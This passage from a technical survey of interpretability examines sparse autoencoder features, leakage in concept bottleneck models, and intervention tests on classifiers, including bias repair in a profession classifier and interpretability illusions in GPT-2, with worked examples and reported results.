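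Automatic naming also introduces errors. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, supposedly about mathematical and programming notation, almost perfectly identified the topics of news articles in three tasks, but it was actually responding to the length of the text. The classification tasks revealed both mistakes, which is a good reason to test names on labelled examples as well as on the texts used to generate them.

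### Features that do not reappear

Autoencoders trained on the same language model often learn different features, although a feature that reflects something in the model should appear each time. Ghosh and colleagues matched features one to one between autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match among those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million. Yet the best single feature for a given concept classified about equally well in all the runs. A probe can therefore score well using features that another run would not reproduce.

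Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were especially unstable. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the language model predicted text without it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens. They make one direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in activations. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with one feature, or with several features whose components in other directions cancel. For example, 10 × (0.8, 0.6) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (16, 0), and other pairs of mirror-image vectors give the same sum at suitable strengths. Each run finds a different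 combination. Deleting the first feature in this example leaves (8, −6). The −6 is no longer cancelled and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important even though it corresponds to no concept.

The same direction can make a reconstruction look better than it is. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the content is. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Excluding features close to that direction from the ranking also works and requires no retraining.

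The problem depends on the model and the type of autoencoder. The two Gemma-2 models tested did not have it, including the 9B model that Kantamneni and colleagues used, so it probably does not explain the poor results on the 113 datasets. A plain lasso-style penalty also prevents it, because using several misaligned features requires a larger total strength. For a sparse probe on an affected model, the risk comes from preselection, which favours features with large strengths. Even with the correction, about a third to a half of all features had no match in another run.

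### Discovery instead of prediction

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. When the task is to detect basketball players, the concept is already known, and anyone with labelled examples can train a probe for it directly. Learned features are more useful when the task is to find the concept, as in "What makes readers click on a headline?" An ordinary probe can predict the clicks, but it doesn't produce a list of possible reasons, such as surprise or a direct request. Peng and colleagues add that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so we should not expect features to beat it. That argument is incomplete, because a less informative input can still be easier to learn from when examples are few. It was reasonable to test for this benefit, but on average there was none.

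The cases above mostly support the distinction. Researchers found the final punctuation, the academic formatting and the wrong grammar labels by looking at features. Kantamneni and colleagues object that an ordinary probe could also have revealed the punctuation and the wrong labels. But they acknowledge that an ordinary probe gives only one combined direction to inspect, while a feature probe separates several independent patterns, and that public websites already provide names and examples for many features.

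Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for explanation. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that AI texts end in full stops, they can count the full stops, and it no longer matters whether the feature had the right name or would appear in another run. A false lead wastes some time. But a list of features cannot show that a classifier ignores a concept, since splitting, absorption or an incomplete dictionary could have hidden the concept. When the concept is already known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe, and using an autoencoder when the same set of features can serve many questions.

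## Checking that the named concepts carry the prediction

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from concept scores alone. This design does not guarantee that its explanations are true of the classifier, because the scores can contain information unrelated to their names. In one experiment, models whose "concepts" were random strings of letters classified more than 85% of images correctly. Several tests can reveal this problem, but some fail when the true concepts are enough to determine the class. The two best-known fixes, a non-linear concept encoder and yes-or-no concepts, reduce the problem but do not ensure that a score measures the concept it is named after.

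### Predicting the class from concept scores

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. A concept encoder turns an image into a score for each named concept, such as "red plumage" or "pointed beak". A classifier, usually linear, then predicts the species of bird from those scores alone, so its logit has no unexplained part like the w·e of the first section. A user can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

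Concept scores can be soft, such as probabilities, or hard, meaning yes or no. The original concept bottleneck models needed people to label every concept in the training images. Label-free concept bottleneck models, from 2023, avoid this by having a language model write the list of concepts and training the encoder to reproduce CLIP's similarity between each image and each phrase on the list.

### Why the names may not matter

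Suppose that the encoder is linear, so the scores are s = Ch, where h is the activation and the matrix C has one row per concept. If a class has the weight vector w and the constant b, its logit is

w·s + b = w·(Ch) + b = (Cᵀw)·h + b

This is an ordinary linear probe on h with the weight vector Cᵀw. Conversely, suppose that someone has already trained a linear probe on h with the weight vector u. The bottleneck model can reproduce it if some w satisfies Cᵀw = u. When C has full column rank, which means that every change to h changes at least one score, there is always a solution:

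w = C(CᵀC)⁻¹u

Full column rank requires at least as many concepts as h has entries. It does not depend on what the concepts are called.

A bottleneck model can reproduce the "cat" classifier from the first section, which has the weight vector (0.5, −1), using two meaningless concepts. "Mancipatio", a term from Roman law, has the row (1, 1), and the random string "yeoxs" has the row (1, −1). With weights of −0.25 and 0.75, the combined weight vector is −0.25(1, 1) + 0.75(1, −1) = (0.5, −1), the same as the original. The photograph h = (2, 1) scores 3 on "mancipatio" and 1 on "yeoxs", so the concepts contribute −0.75 and +0.75. This explanation is arithmetically exact but contains no information about cats.

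Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with activations from ResNet-50. They compared a list of relevant concepts written by GPT-3 with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and with 2,500 random strings. The bottleneck models were more than 85% accurate with either meaningless list, and changing the list had a negligible effect. One explanation consisted of "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". The bottleneck models did not fully match an ordinary linear probe on the same activations, which reached 91.3%, probably in part because their classifiers had a sparsity penalty.

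A model with fewer concepts than dimensions can still come close to the probe. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for a matrix C with random entries. If h has d entries and there are k concepts, the average squared error in reproducing the probe is at most

λₘₐₓ(1 − k/d)‖u‖²

for k below d, and zero otherwise. Here λₘₐₓ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. For ResNet-50, with 2,048 entries, 1,024 random concepts cut this bound in half.

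### Limiting the number of concepts per class

A classifier limited to a few concepts per class is much more constrained. With five non-zero weights, Cᵀw must be a combination of five rows of C, and most probes are not such combinations. Picking five random concepts for a class in advance would lower the bound for ResNet-50 by only a quarter of one per cent.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number of non-zero weights per class. With a limit of five, their model, VLG-CBM, was between 4 and 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five datasets. When they averaged over several limits, the smallest lead fell to half a point and the largest to 30 points. This fits the theory, because a model with poor concepts can compensate by using more of them.

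Despite the theorem, a classifier limited to five random concepts might still predict well. The theorem assumes a fixed set of random concepts, while a sparse classifier can choose the most useful five from thousands. The classifier also only has to rank the right class first, which is easier than reproducing every logit. Training a model on random concepts with the same limit is therefore still worthwhile.

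A limit also fails if the concept labels already reveal the class. In VLG-CBM's training, a language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for its true class. If "yeoxs" is on the goldfinch list and no other, the detector can mark it only in pictures of goldfinches, so the encoder learns to recognise goldfinches and label them "yeoxs". De Santis, Tong and colleagues report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that VLG-CBM's scores still contain hidden information about the class because its concept labels depend on the class in this way.

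In their own method, De Santis and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in an existing classifier. A multimodal language model names each concept and labels about 1,000 images from across the classes for it. They also count the concepts that contribute to each decision instead of the non-zero weights for each class, which avoids the overcounting described in the section on sparse probes.

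Another approach splits the classification into a tree of smaller decisions. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that a tree with m decisions needs about m times as many random concepts as a single bottleneck, because each decision can use only its own concepts.

### Whether SpLiCE avoids the problem

SpLiCE finds concept strengths by solving an optimisation problem for each image. The strengths are not a linear function of h, so the derivation above does not apply to a classifier trained on them. But they approximately rebuild h, so by the formula for concept contributions, a linear classifier that gives each concept vector vᵢ the weight u·vᵢ approximately reproduces any probe u. The match improves with the reconstruction, whether the concept vectors come from words or are random. SpLiCE limits this mainly by keeping its lists of concepts short, so that they rebuild the embedding poorly.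 With 512 concepts per image, SpLiCE was as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, so little would stop a classifier from using the whole embedding.

Random vectors did much worse than words in the classification test by Bhalla and colleagues, but that test used fixed text embeddings of the class names as the classifier. A classifier trained on the strengths of the random vectors might do better, so anyone who uses SpLiCE as a bottleneck should train one for comparison, with the same number of active terms.

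The exact size of a concept's strength may also distinguish classes, even if the concept's presence does not. The strengths also reflect CLIP's associations, such as the one between kimonos and dolls, so "doll" could help to identify a kimono in a photograph without any dolls.

### How a score can contain more than its concept

Leakage is information about the class that reaches the classifier through concept scores without being part of the concepts' meaning. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how it arises with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half:

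| Height of cluster | Concept | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | A |
| −1 | No | B |
| 1 | Yes | A |
| 2 | Yes | B |

Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the class, because each half contains equal numbers of both classes. But a concept encoder's score tends to rise with height, so the four clusters get four different scores. A classifier that compared each point with its nearest neighbours was 86% accurate with these soft scores. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to chance, 50%.

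Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) tested a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "3" and "4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the concepts should have carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even, yet the model was about 69% accurate.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept contains information about another. If the score for "red plumage" also depends on beak shape, an explanation could attribute evidence from the beak to the plumage.

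### Tests for leakage

The simplest test is to retrain the model with random or irrelevant names and see whether accuracy falls. Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. It uses entropy to measure whether an image's similarity scores are concentrated on a few concepts, as one would expect of a relevant list, or spread evenly. Lower entropy means more concentrated scores. On ImageNet-100, the vision-language model SAIL clearly separated the relevant list, with an entropy of 3.66, from a list of Roman law terms, with 4.50. With CLIP, the two lists were practically tied at 4.48, and on bird photographs the Roman law terms had slightly lower entropy than real bird attributes. The check is therefore unreliable for CLIP, the model that most label-free methods use.

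A second test keeps the names but shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a fish may get the labels of a bus. Park (2026) did this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* with 892 concepts on CIFAR-100. A label-free model was 65.3% accurate with shuffled labels and 64.8% accurate with the real ones. A model with hard concepts fell to 1%, the level of guessing. Park had to switch off the label-free method's quality filter, which would have rejected every shuffled concept, so this failure would not occur in normal use. The result still shows that the label-free model's accuracy was not evidence for its concepts. The hard-concept model may have passed the test simply because an encoder trained on shuffled labels learns little except how common each concept is, so it may give every image nearly the same answers.

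Another check is to compare a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts. One of these, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a classifier given only the true concepts could get at most 60% right. A bottleneck model with soft scores got 91%. At least 31 percentage points must have come from something other than the concepts' meaning.

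Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for class information where there should be little. Their test has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest.
2. Train one linear classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts.
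3. Record how much better the scores predict the class than the true labels do, counting negative differences as zero.
4. Repeat with more and more concepts, average the differences, and rescale the result so that its maximum is 1.

They applied it to images of simple shapes (Shapes3D), celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB):

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human concept labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
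| Label-free | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

VLG-CBM's class predictions on Shapes3D were almost random and its scores had little information to leak, so its low value there is not a success. Its high value on CelebA is more worrying because the model predicted the class almost perfectly.

The low values for CUB are not very reassuring either. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that the true concept labels in CUB identify the species with 100% accuracy. So once the test includes enough concepts, the model's concept scores cannot do better than the true labels, even if the scores have nothing to do with the concepts they are named after.

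The same limitation applies to a definition from information theory. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores s add about the class y for someone who already knows the true concepts t:

I(y; s | t) = H(y | t) − H(y | s, t)

H(y | t) is the average uncertainty about the class once t is known. To estimate the leakage, one trains one classifier on t and another on both s and t, then subtracts the second classifier's average log loss on new data from the first's. For example, losses of 1.2 and 0.9 give a leakage of 0.3. If t determines the class, H(y | t) is zero, so the leakage is also zero, whatever the scores contain.

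Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimate usually fell when the true leakage fell, but it was sometimes negative, which true leakage cannot be. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. The method needs true concept labels, which label-free models are meant to do without.

One test that needs no true concept labels replaces the model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to artificial pictures of two kinds of robot that differ in their body parts. For a label-free model trained on CLIP's concept labels, supplying the true labels lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no lowered it by a similar amount, although this did not change which concepts the model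 marked as present.

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the model relied on leakage. But part of the drop could also have occurred because the classifier was trained on soft scores and tested on rounded ones. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) avoids this problem by training a new probe on each kind of score and comparing the probes' accuracy. Even then, leakage does not explain the whole difference, because soft scores also contain legitimate information about how certain the encoder is.

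### What the repairs achieve

Tapli and colleagues recommend a non-linear concept encoder, which has two linear layers with a step between them that sets negative values to zero. The model then no longer reduces to a single linear map of h. With this encoder, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 85% to roughly 60%. The concept list now affects accuracy, but guessing would give 1%, so the scores for random strings still contain a lot of information about the class.

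This can happen because the encoder learns to predict the similarity between each string and the image according to a vision-language model. These similarities are dot products and therefore linear functions of that model's image embedding. If the encoder learned them perfectly, the whole classifier would be a linear probe on that embedding, and the original derivation would apply again.

A non-linear encoder therefore doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after. It could give "mancipatio" a high score for every goldfish and a low score for everything else. Tapli and colleagues also train the classifier to imitate an ordinary linear probe, which raises accuracy by about three percentage points. This training rewards the classifier for using any class information in the scores, whether or not it belongs to the named concepts, and they acknowledge that the resulting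 models still need to be checked for leakage.

Hard concepts reduce each score to a yes-or-no answer, which removes the information in its exact size. This can lower accuracy only slightly. In experiments by Park, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. But many yes-or-no answers together can still identify the class, even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose each meaningless concept divides the space of activations with a random plane through the origin. Two activations at an angle of θ degrees then get different answers with probability θ/180. With 2,500 such concepts, two images 30 degrees apart would differ on about 417 answers, and two images 60 degrees apart would differ on about 833. A classifier could use these patterns to tell similar images from dissimilar ones. Hard concepts are therefore safest when the number of concepts per class is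 also limited.

Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues constructed data in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class and obvious for the other, so uncertainty identified the class. Hard (rounded) concepts gave 52% accuracy. The researchers then ran the encoder many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded the answer each time, and averaged the answers. This raised accuracy to 95%. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should.

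If people know which concepts should matter for each class, they can remove the other connections. In the clothing experiment, this lowered the accuracy of the soft model to 57%, below the 60% that the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis and colleagues also add a separate input for information that the concepts lack, which raises accuracy to 92%. Like w·e, this input keeps the unexplained evidence apart from the named concepts. However, fixing the connections in advance prevents people from discovering that a classifier relies on an unexpected concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an alternative method that penalises class information in the scores during training, and reports that this also reduces leakage between concepts.

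An analyst must separately check whether a score matches its name, using concept labels that do not depend on the class. Debole and colleagues compared CLIP's concept labels with the true ones on Shapes3D and found that only about a third of its positive labels were right. A label-free model trained with CLIP still predicted the class with an F1 score of 0.96. Models trained on human labels also leaked, meaning that their scores contained additional information about the class, so the analyst has to check for leakage even when the concepts are accurate.

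## Checking by intervention that the classifier uses the concepts

One can test whether a classifier relies on a concept by changing the input, an activation or a weight and observing how the output changes. Such edits showed that an attempt to remove a bias from a toxic-comment filter had probably reversed the bias instead. Edits also removed most of the influence of gender from a profession classifier. But an edit can mislead if it changes the output through a route that the model does not normally use, or if it has no effect because another route carries the same concept.

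### Why weights and accuracy are not enough

Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that recognises gender and one that recognises profession then give the same answers, so accuracy on similar data cannot distinguish them. A sparse probe that imitates either classifier could put its weight on gender or on profession and match its answers equally well.

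For a linear decision layer, the weight on a concept's direction is known exactly, and simple arithmetic gives the effect of deleting the concept. But this does not show whether a direction named "glasses" responds to glasses, or what happens to a concept in earlier, non-linear layers. Those questions require an experiment, and there are three things to change:

| Change | What a response shows | What it leaves open |
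|---|---|---|
| The input, such as adding a word | The whole classifier reacts to this edit | Which property of the edit caused the reaction |
| An activation, such as removing a concept | Later layers react to this direction | Whether the name is right, and whether the model normally uses this route |
| A probe's weights, such as setting one to zero | The probe relied on this concept score | Whether the original classifier relies on the concept |

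### Adding a word to toxic comments

The comment filter Toxic-BERT treated mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity, and its successor, Debiased-BERT, was meant to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse decision layers and listed the words that most strongly activated the entries each layer used. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of Toxic-BERT's lists for toxicity and 43% of Debiased-BERT's lists for non-toxicity, so the correction seemed to have reversed the bias rather than removed it.

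The test was to add the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had classified correctly. In the three examples given, the toxicity score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. A score below 0.5 counts as non-toxic, so the classification changed in all three.

These examples are weak evidence by themselves because the scores started so close to the threshold that almost any disturbance could have changed the verdict. A shift in log-odds that lowers a score from 0.52 to 0.49 would lower a score of 0.90 only to 0.89. Overall, adding the word changed the verdict for 74.4% of the comments, so its effect was usually large compared with the model's margin. Either most comments scored close to 0.5 or the word usually had a larger effect than in these examples.

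The original decision layer classified 62.2% of the same comments as non-toxic once they contained the word. It may have misclassified some of them already. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, the original layer was 91.6% accurate and the sparse layer 87.6%. If the comments came from that set, these accuracies imply that the original layer had already misclassified at most about 22% of them, so the word changed its classification of at least 40%. The sparse layer therefore also revealed a weakness in the original model.

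Wong and colleagues do not report what happens when a neutral word such as "furniture" is added instead, so part of the effect may come from ending an insult with any unrelated noun. However, the word lists favour the explanation based on identity, because the added word was chosen using them.

Wong and colleagues also edited photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". Some of these edits also changed the original classifier's prediction.

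### Removing "glasses" from SpLiCE's descriptions

Bhalla and colleagues tested concept edits on the celebrity photographs in CelebA. They set the strengths of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in each photograph's SpLiCE description, then measured the effect on linear probes and zero-shot classifiers:

| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
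| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The edit was fairly selective. It lowered probe accuracy by 29 percentage points on glasses and by four on gender. Because the weights were fixed, the drop on gender means the gender probe had also used glasses as evidence, perhaps because men and women in the photographs wear them at different rates.

Bhalla and colleagues note that one could edit the probe's weights instead. Setting either a concept's strength or its weight to zero removes its contribution to a score. When several classes or probes use the same strengths, zeroing a strength removes the concept from all their scores, while zeroing one weight removes it from only one.

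Neither edit shows that the information about glasses is gone. A new probe might recover it from related terms, such as "sunglasses", if these are still on the list. The comparison between the "before" and "after" scores is fair because both use embeddings rebuilt from SpLiCE's terms. But these embeddings leave out the reconstruction error, so a classifier that uses CLIP's original embeddings might still detect glasses from information in the error.

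### Keeping the reconstruction error

To edit the original activation, one should change only the part that belongs to the concept. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary vectors, z the list of concept strengths, a the fixed offset and e the reconstruction error, so that h = a + Dz + e. Changing the strengths to z′ and keeping everything else gives

h′ = a + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

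Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because replacing h with a + Dz′ deletes the error as well as editing the concept.

The "cat" classifier from the first section shows how misleading this can be. Its weights are (0.5, −1), and the photograph has the activation (2, 1), for pointy ears and a leash. Suppose that the dictionary contains only "pointy ears", so the leash is in the error:

| Edit | Activation | Logit, without the constant |
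|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Remove ears, keep error | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Remove ears, drop error | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Leave ears, drop error | (2, 0) | +1 |

Keeping the error correctly shows that the ears had contributed +1. Dropping the error also deletes the leash, which had contributed −1, so the ears look irrelevant. In the last row, dropping the error changes the output even though the concept stays the same.

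In a final linear layer, the error-preserving edit only confirms the arithmetic. It is informative in earlier layers, where one has to run the rest of the network to see the effect. Even there, the edited activation may be one that no real input would produce, such as one that represents a dog's fur and leash but not the dog.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such edits to repair a classifier without any data that separated the right evidence from the wrong evidence. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The repair had four steps:

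1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations at every layer into learned features and an error, which stays in the computation.
2. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects.
3. Look at the texts that activate each of these features most and the words it makes the model more likely to predict, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
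4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.

Deleting every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They multiplied the change in a feature's strength by the slope of the loss, measured at ten points between the actual strength and zero. This left 67 features, of which they judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

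They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "gender" column shows how well its answers predict a person's gender, so the ideal value is 50%. The last column gives the accuracy on the profession for the group with the worst result:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
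| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons set to their averages | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on gender and that much of this reliance passed through the deleted features. Indiscriminate damage to the classifier could also have made its answers less predictive of gender, but would be very unlikely to raise its accuracy on profession by 27 points. The evidence applies to the 55 features as a group, since some of them may have had no effect. The third row shows how useful the repair is, but it isn't evidence about what the original classifier used, because retraining produces a different classifier.

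The researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons in the fourth row, but these still worked less well than the features. When they used the same data to choose 55 features, the results for profession and gender were almost the same as with human judgment, but the result for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

Later studies repeated the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject and improved accuracy on profession by 1.7%. The new features accounted for some of what had been part of the error, which is another reason not to treat the error as noise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method to find the relevant features in three language models. Accuracy on profession was similar or slightly better, and accuracy on gender stayed near 50%.

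### Edits that create their own route

A successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes the output 2h₂ + h₃ from the second and third entries. The output is always x and comes from the third entry, because the first entry does not affect the output and the second is always zero.

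We can change the activation for x = 0 from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) by matching its component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) to that of the activation for x = 1. The output then becomes 1, as if the input had changed, but the third entry is still 0. The edit uses the difference between the inputs in an entry that the network ignores to change an entry that is normally inactive.

Concept contributions have the same weakness. If a dictionary contained this direction, the direction's contribution for x = 1 would be 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is the whole output. The error would be (0.5, −0.5, 1), and its contribution would be −1 + 1 = 0. The explanation would look complete, although the signal travels through the third entry.

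Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. A typical sentence mentions that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for directions that carry the order of the two names, then copied the values along them from a sentence with the names reversed. This should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much of its preference for "Mary" disappeared, so a value above 100% means that it preferred "John" on average:

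| What they copied | Neurons in layer 8 | Running total of all layers so far |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the neurons no longer seems to matter once one removes the part of it that cannot affect the output. Copying all the neurons' activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The direction in the running total passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in the neurons after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the original direction there probably reflects the geometry of the space rather than something the layer learned. They therefore recommend searching in places like the running total, which all the information has to pass through, and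 using evidence beyond the final output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of the toy network makes the supposedly false direction look like the real one. The objection weakens the general definition, but the checks in the table are still useful, because an analyst who saw only the 46.7% would have concluded that layer 8 had a role that the other two rows do not support.

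### Used concepts that look dispensable

A classifier may use a concept even if deleting that concept changes nothing. Suppose a later layer takes the larger of two features, "grass" and "lawn", and both have a strength of 1. Deleting either one alone leaves the result at 1, while deleting both reduces it to 0. Testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the classifier ignores both.

The second route may also be inactive until the edit is made. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that some parts of a language model become active only when another part is deleted, and then compensate for the deleted part.

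Deleting related features together helps, as in the profession classifier. One can also run the opposite test, which keeps a small set of features and replaces everything else with its average. Marks and colleagues used both tests to study how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. They measured how much of the model's performance a set C preserves with

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

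where m(C) is the performance with only C intact, m(M) that of the full model, and m(∅) that with everything replaced by averages. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the performance, and deleting only a few of them eliminated it. About 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because a single error term can contain many concepts.

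### Controls for an intervention

Each control rules out a different explanation for the result:

- **An edit that changes nothing.** Run the whole procedure with z′ = z. If the output changes, the procedure itself disturbs the model.
- **Random edits of equal size.** Move the activation equally far in random directions, or delete equally strong concepts chosen at random. For inputs, add a neutral word or object.
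- **Realistic values.** Replace a strength with one from another input as well as with zero, which may be unusual for that concept.
- **Different strengths.** Make the edit gradually larger. An effect that appears only at extreme values says little about ordinary inputs.
- **Other outputs.** Check whether the edit also changes predictions that should not depend on the concept.
- **Other routes.** Edit the whole layer, and delete the concept together with others that could replace it.

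Random directions are a weak control because they are usually nearly orthogonal to a classifier's weight vector, so moving along them barely changes the logit. Deleting other concepts from the same dictionary is a harder test because real activations vary along those concepts' directions.

Wong and colleagues used a control of this kind in a study of ImageNet errors. For more than 30% of the sparse classifier's errors, setting one entry to zero corrected the answer. When people were shown an image representing the strongest entry for the wrong class, they said its pattern was present in the misclassified photograph about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen entry. This control tests whether the pattern is in the photograph. To test whether the correction is specific to that entry, one would also have to set other entries of similar strength to zero and count how often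 that corrects the error.

A failed control does not always invalidate the whole result. Removing "glasses" also lowered accuracy on gender, so the edit was not perfectly specific to glasses, but the glasses probe still depended on the "glasses" concept.
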